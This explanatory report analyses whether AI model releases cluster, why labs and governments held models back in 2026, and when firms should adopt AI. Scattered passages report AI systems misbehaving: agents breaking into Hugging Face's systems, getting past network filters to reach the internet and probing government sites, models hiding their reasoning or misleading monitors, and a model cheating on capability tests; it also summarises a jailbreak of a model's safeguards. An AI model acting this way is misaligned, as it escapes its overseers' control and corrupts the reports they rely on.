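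Finally, a company that drills a dry well bears most of the cost itself. Studies of drilling therefore show how firms respond to their own possible losses, but a flawed AI model can also harm people who never bought or used it. Research on software patches is more relevant here, because users bear much of the harm when a vendor is slow to fix a flaw. Vendors fixed flaws faster after the flaws became public, when delay was more likely to damage their reputation and drive away customers. This fits the earlier single-lab example, in which a lab had little reason to wait when others bore most of the harm.

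## Do AI releases cluster? Counts of dates and capability gains

AI companies release models more often than they did in 2023, but there is little public evidence that the releases come in bursts. Weeks with several launches are about as common as they would be if launch dates were random. Capability has also risen fairly steadily since late 2024, after one clear jump when reasoning models arrived. However, this evidence covers only release dates, and outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model.

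### How many releases there are

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A September 2026 version of the data covers 230 models released between February 2023 and 13 August 2026. Many of these came out together, such as the three sizes of GPT-5. Counting all the models a lab released on the same day as one launch gives 184 launches.

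Other counts use different definitions. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted only the flagship models of seven labs. Keenable's automatically generated report, *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), counted all public language models that an online tracker listed for ten labs.

| What counts as a release | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that took the highest ECI score | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 by 13 August |
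| Flagship models of seven labs (Segreto) | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 by 16 July |
| Launches of models with an ECI score | 39 | 44 | 50 | 51 by 13 August |
| Language models of ten labs (Keenable) | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 by 31 July |

The total for 2025 therefore ranges from 7 to 84, depending on the definition. Using a much wider definition, Malik's *70 Years of AI* counts 944 models for 2024 alone in Epoch AI's full database.

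By the strictest definition, which counts only models that take the ECI lead, the pace has hardly changed since 2024, with a new leader about every eight weeks in each year. But in Keenable's figures for record-setting models, which use another index, the average gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

Segreto reports that the average gap between flagship releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, and attributes much of this to new labs entering the field. Yet the two leading labs sped up about as much as the whole group. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 29 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor updates, also found that these two labs accelerated, but found no sustained acceleration at Google, Meta or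 DeepSeek.

Epoch AI's data show a smaller fall in the average time between launches. For Segreto's seven labs, with smaller models included, the average fell from 29 days in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch AI dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and scores it close to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### What chance alone would produce

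A constant-rate model, or Poisson process, shows how many busy weeks to expect by luck. It assumes that launches arrive at a steady average rate and that one launch makes another neither more nor less likely. If the average is λ launches a week, the probability of exactly k launches in a week is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Keenable's 84 releases in 2025 average about 1.6 a week. At that rate, 20% of weeks would have no release, 32% would have one and 26% would have two. The remaining 22%, or 11 to 12 weeks a year, would have three or more.

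Real bunching would produce more busy weeks and more empty weeks than the constant-rate model predicts. Both raise the ratio of the variance of the weekly counts to their mean. This ratio averages 1 under the constant-rate model, rises above 1 when launches bunch and falls below 1 when they are evenly spaced. Over 52 weeks at a constant rate, it falls between about 0.65 and 1.42 in 95% of cases. The table gives ratios calculated from Epoch AI's dates, with weeks starting on Monday.

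| Year | Average days between launches | Ratio when every model counts | Ratio when every launch counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2026, to mid-August | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

When every model is counted separately, releases in the first three years look more bunched than chance can easily explain, but the effect disappears when models released together count as one launch. Five weeks in 2025 had three or more launches, compared with an expected 3.8, and six weeks in 2026 did, compared with an expected 6.7. Four-week periods would reveal slower waves of releases, but their ratios, 1.1 in 2025 and 1.3 in 2026, are also within the range of chance.

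This test could miss a weak effect. If every ten launches set off one extra launch soon afterwards, the ratio would rise only to about 1.2, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a single year of data. If every ten set off three, the ratio would rise to about 2, which should be detectable.

### Whether one lab's launch brings on another's

Labs usually space out their own launches, which lowers the ratio and could hide a habit of following rivals, so it helps to look at pairs of labs directly.

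Epoch AI's data includes 47 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between January 2025 and 13 August 2026. Of the first 46, 16 were followed by a launch from one of the other two labs within the next seven days. The last launch is excluded because there is no later data. If each lab had launched at random at its own average rate, about 14 would be expected. Including same-day launches raises the count to 19 and the expected number to 16. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

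OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day twice, on 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026. This could be chance, since all 47 launches fell on weekdays, and random weekday launches by the three labs would produce between one and two such coincidences over the period. The two labs may also have been competing deliberately, because a lab with a finished model can easily move its launch by a day.

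### Three well-known clusters

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 13th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. By Willison's count, the model people considered best changed five times that month, "depending mostly on vibes". Of the three releases, only Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI lead. GPT-5.1 was the only one of the 47 launches followed within 11 days by launches from both rivals, while random timing would produce about three.

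Seven labs made eight launches between 5 and 19 February 2026, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. The year's average was 3.4 launches per 15 days. However, people picked out this fortnight because it was busy. At the average rate, there is about a 60% chance that at least one 15-day stretch between January and mid-August would contain eight or more launches. There were even more launches between 14 and 28 April, when labs made nine.

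August and September 2026 are the best candidate for a real burst, but the data are poor. Epoch AI's table ends on 13 August, after five launches in 13 days, which is only slightly unusual. GPT-6 Astra was out by 12 September, when Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had set records. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a much broader tracker, lists 36 releases in August and 59 in September, against a monthly average of about 26 for the year.

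If all 59 September entries were separate launches, chance would be very unlikely to explain the total. But the tracker may count some models more than once. In a ranking from the same site, LM Market Cap's *Weekly AI Performance Report*, three of the top ten entries are "batch" versions of models also listed under their ordinary names. If each launch adds three entries to the tracker, the chance of a month at least as busy as September is about 6%, based on the average for July to October.

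### Whether capability arrives in steps

Even if launch dates don't bunch, labs could still hold back improvements and release them in large jumps. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since the first one came out in September 2024. The clearest step in the data is at that changeover, where the new trend line starts nearly 5 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

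Since then, progress has stayed close to a straight line. Every model that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 scored within about two points of the line, which is less than two months of progress. This is evidence against long quiet periods followed by large jumps in the best public model. It doesn't show that labs release models promptly, because an equal delay for every model would leave the line just as straight.

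Longer waits for a new leader have not reliably led to bigger gains, as the four longest and four shortest show.

| Model that took the lead | Days since the previous leader's release | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 |
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 |
| o1-mini | 84 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 |

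Across all 17 changes of leader, the rank correlation between the wait and the gain is −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means longer waits always come with larger gains. Leaving out the unusual year after GPT-4 changes it only to 0.11.

Changes of leader involve several labs, so they are a poor test of whether a single lab bunches its releases. Comparing each lab's new best model with its own previous best gives a correlation of 0.03 for OpenAI and 0.39 for Anthropic. With only 13 jumps per lab, Anthropic's figure could be due to chance. Even a strong correlation could reflect fixed release costs instead of waiting to learn.

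The scores are also too imprecise for small jumps to mean much. Fourteen of the 17 gains are below 3 points, while Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for a single model often spans 4 to 6 points. Epoch AI notes that its list of leaders counts any increase as a change at the top, and that scores shift slightly whenever it adds new results.

The frequency of launches and the size of gains can also change independently. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward trend. Using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Tunguz found a large gain about every three and a half months, with smaller ones in between. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, which brought only a small gain.

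Leading labs may now accumulate less progress before each release than they used to. Under the earlier formula for fixed release costs, a lab should shorten its release interval by about a third if its research becomes 2.3 times as fast, which is roughly the rise in the ECI trend. In Segreto's figures, OpenAI's interval fell by two thirds and Anthropic's by three quarters. A fall in the cost of each release, or a rise in the cost of delay, could explain why the intervals shortened more than the formula predicts. Segreto attributes the change to labs releasing smaller updates instead of saving everything for an annual flagship.

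### Evidence from task length

METR's time horizon is a second way to look for steps. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. At that rate, o1-mini's 6.6-point gain corresponds to about a 2.5-fold increase, and the median gain of 2 points to an increase of about a third.

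Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on several measures and checked how well each predicted later ones. For the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on unusual coding problems, showed no acceleration. The conclusions were broadly the same when the study drew straight lines between record-setting models, which it did so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

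The date of the acceleration is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024 on the ECI, five months before any reasoning model came out, and in October 2024 on METR's measure.

METR's data are less useful for 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR skips some models and may measure others some time after their release. The tests are also running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A jump between two such models could come entirely from the scoring rule.

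Claims of a sudden jump early in 2026 also look weak on this measure. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error. At a stricter 80% success rate, it was on the trend or slightly below it.

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger candidate for a real jump in capability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that Astra, released in 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes was ahead of the forecast. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI had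 been saving up improvements or had made a sudden advance.

### Errors and other causes

Missing launches and wrong dates can create or hide clusters. Epoch AI's table lists no launches between 7 August and 19 September 2025, but another Epoch AI table lists DeepSeek-V3.1 on 21 August and an update to Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 5 September. The first table also gives a January 2024 date for a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023. DemandSphere corrected six release dates in one audit of its tracker, which covered about 42 models.

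The count also depends on the choice of date. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so a count of announcements would put it in a different year from a count of releases. Version names also make counting harder, because one lab may give a small update a new number while another changes its model under the same name.

If better data did reveal a burst, it could have been caused by waiting under uncertainty, but also by rivals' announcements or new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, which are AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

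No published study has tested Buhai's predictions or whether option value causes AI releases to bunch. Such a test would need the date each model first became usable inside the lab. Researchers could then compare the variance-to-mean ratio for completion dates with the ratio for release dates. If labs finished models at scattered times but released them in clusters, something between completion and release must have brought the releases together. If the completion dates were already clustered, shared chips or research advances would be a more likely cause.

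To separate learning from other reasons for delay, researchers would also need the dates and results of important tests, along with planned launch dates and when labs changed them. They could then check whether a release became more likely just after a test settled a doubt, allowing for rivals' launches, new chips and scheduled events. The records must include models that labs never released, since a lab that learns bad news may cancel a launch and leave no public date.

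## Cases in which labs or governments held models back

Individual cases sometimes show why a lab released a model when it did, which release dates alone don't. For each case, it helps to ask what was uncertain, what was irreversible, what people learned during the hold, what ended it and whether a burst of releases followed.

A hold fits option reasoning if the decision-maker expected to learn something that could change the release, and then acted on what it learned. It is a plain safety limit if the decision-maker withholds the model until it meets some standard, with no planned release date. Other holds are neither, such as when the lab was still finishing the product or a government intervened.

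### GPT-2, GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a clear early example of option reasoning. Nobody knew whether people would use the model to mass-produce spam or fake news, and OpenAI could not recall the weights once it had published them. It released the smaller versions first, found no strong evidence of misuse, and then published the largest. By then, other researchers had published their own copy of the full-sized model, so holding back the original protected little. Epoch AI's benchmark data start too late to show whether a burst of releases followed.

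Less is public about GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and OpenAI spent some of those seven months turning the result into a usable product and testing it. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Buck and Anders count ten months between November 2023, when the method behind it already existed under the name "Q\*", and its release. OpenAI still had to turn that method into a finished model, so it probably had something it could release for much less than ten months.

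Neither GPT-4 nor o1-mini prompted a burst of better models from rivals. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 kept the lead for almost a year, and the next model to beat o1-mini was OpenAI's own o1. A new training method is a simpler explanation for o1-mini's large gain than improvements OpenAI had saved up.

Buck and Anders estimate that working inside a leading AI company is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is Buck's median guess and is close to the median view of the company staff Buck asked. It covers everything that would help someone make AI go well, including safety methods and how companies behave under pressure, so it does not measure how long labs hold models back on average. Buck and Anders think insiders now have only a small lead on models themselves, because competition pushes labs to release models soon after training and testing them. They doubt that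 OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, but they expect insiders' lead to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Before it had finished training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected the model to be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before it let staff use the model widely, the first time it had run such a check. Internal use began on 24 February. In tests, Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

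Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity only. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic held the model back voluntarily, and states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to.

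Anthropic was already fairly sure Mythos could help attackers. It did not know whether it could build safeguards that stopped them without stopping ordinary programmers, or how fast defenders could repair the flaws the model found. If an attacker used the model to break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing it would not undo the damage. In a passage Willison quotes, the company said it planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

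During the hold, Anthropic learned that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, but only 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The count of fixes came early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and probably missed some.

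The hold ended because of new safeguards, not because defenders had caught up. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. As long as the safeguards held, the public could use Fable without ending the head start that Glasswing gave defenders.

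The timing of this decision is a little odd. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release, but it launched Fable a week later. Decisive test results may have arrived in that week, but outside organisations had been testing Fable's safeguards for weeks, so preparations for the launch must have been well advanced. Anthropic also says that it accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as possible. So besides waiting for good news about the model, it made the release less risky by limiting what the model would do.

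The hold may have used up much of Anthropic's lead. Fable came out 15 weeks after Mythos entered internal use. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. If so, the hold took up between 23% and 37% of Anthropic's lead, counted from 24 February. But on 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. If the two models were equivalent, the hold took up 78% of the lead. By comparison, the lab in the earlier worked example should wait for a perfect test only if the delay costs it less than about 64% of its earnings. Anthropic's lead was probably longer than the comparison with Sol suggests, because Sol did not produce a complete working attack on its own when OpenAI tested it on Chromium and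 Firefox.

The length of the hold also depends on what counts as releasing Mythos. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues that such delays may do more harm than good, counts Mythos as still unreleased after four months. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, has stayed restricted to approved partners. When Anthropic updated both models on 1 September, it again released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

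### Other reasons to hold Mythos back

Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve Mythos to everyone, which could explain part of the delay. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it when capacity allowed. However, a lab can manage a shortage with high prices and usage limits, as Anthropic did with Fable. A shortage also would not explain why Anthropic let its Glasswing partners use Mythos only for cybersecurity.

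Publicity is another possible motive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the restricted release as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch story cited by Machine Herald (2026). Days later, OpenAI gave its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams.

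Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of the flaws, although publishing them before they were fixed would have helped attackers. The claim that Mythos was nothing special is harder to accept, because Anthropic cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A desire for publicity also doesn't explain why Anthropic later annoyed paying customers with broad safeguards and a new rule that it would keep their data for 30 days. The company could have wanted both attention and safety.

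Anthropic may also have wanted to stop rivals from copying the model by training their own systems on its answers. It says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this, and limiting access to a few dozen partners makes copying harder. We can't use the launch date to separate this motive from the fear of cyberattacks, because Fable's defences against both arrived on the same day.

### The export controls on Fable

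On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

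This time the uncertainty was about a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

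The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, after 19 days offline. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had written that the government hoped to lift the block once Anthropic fixed the safety problem. By that account, the government was waiting for good news, but the two sides were also bargaining. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, these promises may have mattered more than the repair. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest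 in showing that the order was a mistake.

The government lost no sales while Fable was offline, so officials may hold a model back for too long. A lab may release one too early for much the same reason, because it loses sales by waiting but bears little of the harm when someone misuses its model.

Anthropic was able to withdraw a hosted model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it could not take back anything they had learned from the model in three days.

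### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI called the step voluntary because it had agreed to a request, but said this kind of process should not become the norm.

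OpenAI had already concluded that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it was less sure what people could do by combining Sol with other tools. OpenAI also used the preview to find out whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, which is easier to learn from real users than from tests.

During the 13-day preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the government had approved the launch, and a White House official as replying that companies needed no such permission. OpenAI had promised a broad release "in the coming weeks" from the start, and the article mentions no test result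 that led to the launch. This looks more like a short procedural delay than a wait for information that might have stopped the launch.

The two interventions pushed releases closer together. Without them, the public would have had Fable continuously from 9 June and might have had GPT-5.6 from 26 June, 17 days later. Instead, Fable returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 arrived eight days later. That gap is weak evidence of a burst, since rivals' launches fairly often fall about a week apart by chance.

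### OpenAI's two pauses

In August and September, OpenAI held back work on unfinished models. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and let each kind of work resume only after a separate check. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

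When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was using smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This resembles the staged projects that Roberts and Weitzman analysed, in which a cheap step shows whether an expensive one is worth taking. OpenAI estimated that one precaution, its new monitoring, used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

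OpenAI also delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and its later tests supported that view. In simple examples of option value, such bad news cancels a release, but Astra was out by 12 September with changed safeguards.

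The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not do this. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would restart after confirming the repair and attacking the system again to look for other weaknesses.

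OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also reports that lawmakers and experts were pressing AI labs to slow down. OpenAI may have paused partly to reassure them, but it had also found a specific fault and set conditions for restarting. It gave no restart date and said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

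Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October in offline environments. Removing the internet connection solved the problem because OpenAI no longer had to know whether its filters would stop every attempt to get through.

Ending a training pause is unlikely to cause an immediate burst of releases, because no finished models have piled up.

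### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

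An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic said it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company gave a release date for the models or ruled out releasing them.

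Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. This weakens the real-options case for waiting, because a lab will learn very little from a few more months of testing if the model can hide a flaw from every available test. A lab that expects the release to do more harm than good should shelve the model until someone invents a better test or safeguard. Shelving would cost less if labs kept their best models in-house and sold products built on them for business, science and mathematics, an idea Mills describes.

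The sources are anonymous, and the article names no model that either company has decided to withhold permanently. It is stronger evidence of a dispute inside the labs than of a policy. But if the sources are right about the capability gap, Buck and Anders's argument that competition keeps insiders' lead small may already be out of date.

### Which holds fit option reasoning?

Holding back a model is most convincing as a real option when the lab could have learned something that would have changed its decision. The cases below are grouped by that standard.

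| Hold | Length | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Largest version of GPT-2 | Nine months | Option reasoning, because OpenAI looked for misuse before publishing weights it could not recall |
| GPT-4 and o1 | Up to seven and ten months | Neither, on the public evidence, because OpenAI was still developing and testing the models |
| A public model at the level of Mythos | 15 weeks | Mostly option reasoning, although Anthropic was building safeguards as well as learning |
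| Mythos with fewer safeguards | Since February 2026 | Plain safety limit, with access only for approved partners |
| Export controls on Fable | 19 days | Neither for Anthropic, which had no choice; partly option reasoning for the government |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Neither, because OpenAI agreed to a government request and expected to launch within weeks |
| OpenAI's largest training run | On hold in August 2026 | Option reasoning, because smaller runs would inform the decision to start |
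| Astra | About five weeks at most after 7 August | Partly option reasoning, because tests changed the safeguards but did not stop the release |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Plain safety limit, with conditions for restarting but no date |
| Models in the November report | Unknown | Plain safety limit, if the companies adopt what some staff want |

The cases support the idea that labs sometimes wait to learn, especially when they fear cyberattacks. They give much less support to the idea that this waiting ends in bursts of releases. None of these holds clearly ended with several labs releasing models they had held back. The closest example, in July 2026, involved two companies and government intervention in both cases.

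## Organisations that adopt AI: waiting, piloting and adopting together

When a lab releases a model, companies and public bodies still have to decide when to start using it. They usually need to connect it to their data, change procedures and train staff, and they cannot recover those costs if they change their minds. They also expect labs to offer something better soon.

### Skipping versions

Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that people who expect a technology to keep improving have good reason to delay buying it. This can hold even when nothing is uncertain.

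Suppose a model saves a firm $10,000 a month and costs $100,000 to install. Everyone knows that a version that saves twice as much will arrive in six months and will need a new $100,000 installation.

| Choice | Net gain over two years |
|---|---|
| Install today's version and keep it | $140,000 |
| Install today's version, then the next one | $220,000 |
| Skip today's version and install the next one | $260,000 |

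The firm should skip today's version because six months of savings would not pay for installing it. If upgrading cost only $30,000, installing both versions would be worth $290,000, and the firm should start now.

Firms that skip a version can end up adopting the next one together. If other firms face the same costs but save different amounts, every firm that would save between about $2,800 and $16,700 a month with today's version installs the next one on the day it arrives. This happens only when the improvement is large and firms expect it. If the model instead improved a little every month, firms would start at different times.

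Only the firms that would save more than about $4,200 a month are waiting by choice, since they would install today's version if nothing better were coming. The rest wouldn't profit from today's version, so they wouldn't install it either way.

Later models add uncertainty. In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (1998), Farzin, Huisman and Kort study a firm that doesn't know when the next improvement will come or how large it will be. The firm adopts once the technology passes a certain level, much like a lab with a release threshold. In *Investment in Technological Innovations* (1997), Grenadier and Weiss show that a firm may buy every version, skip one, keep an old one, or buy the old one cheaply after a new one appears. Experience with one version can also affect the firm's later choices.

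### What a pilot buys

*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the investor Gaurav Tewari, models firms that can pilot AI as well as deploy it fully or wait. A firm's gain from AI equals its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's quality. In the main example, the firm's skill is 0.8, today's AI has a quality of 1 and full deployment costs 2. Next year's AI will be better, but the firm doesn't know by how much.

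- **Deploy:** The firm pays 2 and earns 0.8 now. Its skill rises to 1.0, but the installed system captures only part of next year's improvement.
- **Pilot:** The firm pays 0.12 and earns nothing now. Its skill rises to 1.2, and it decides next year whether to deploy.
- **Wait:** The firm pays nothing, its skill stays at 0.8, and it decides next year.

The table shows what each choice is worth in Tewari's examples.

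| Expected quality of next year's AI | Share of the improvement that an installed system captures | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The pilot is valuable because it makes later deployment more likely to be profitable. When the expected quality is 1.8, a firm has about a 5% chance of finding deployment profitable next year if it only waits, and about a 57% chance if it runs the pilot. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.22 for the pilot, nearly twice its price.

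Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive. With an expected quality of 1.8, the firm should deploy now if its system would capture at least 48% of the improvement. With an expected quality of 2.4, that threshold rises to 73%, because the pilot gains more value than deployment does. The threshold is also higher at 1.4, where it is 66%, because there is little improvement to capture.

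If expected quality stays the same, more uncertainty about next year's AI raises the value of both waiting and piloting, but not the value of deploying now.

A pilot is a real option only if its results can change the later decision, so Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to deployment and which would end the project. The skills staff learn in the pilot must also remain useful when the model changes, so they gain more from learning to check an AI's work than from learning the quirks of one product.

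Pilots could also lead to a burst of adoption. If next year's AI reaches a quality of 2, every firm in the example that ran a pilot will deploy it, while those that only waited will not.

The figures are illustrations, not estimates from real firms. The model also assumes that a firm knows beforehand how much it will learn from a pilot. It treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay, so firms that fear losing customers should deploy sooner than it suggests. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software.

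### When society should wait

A firm that adopts AI may harm people outside it, so the best time for the firm to adopt it may not be the best time for society. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks how quickly society should adopt AI that may turn out to be harmful. The answer depends on whether people discover the harm by using AI or by testing it, and on whether they can stop using it afterwards.

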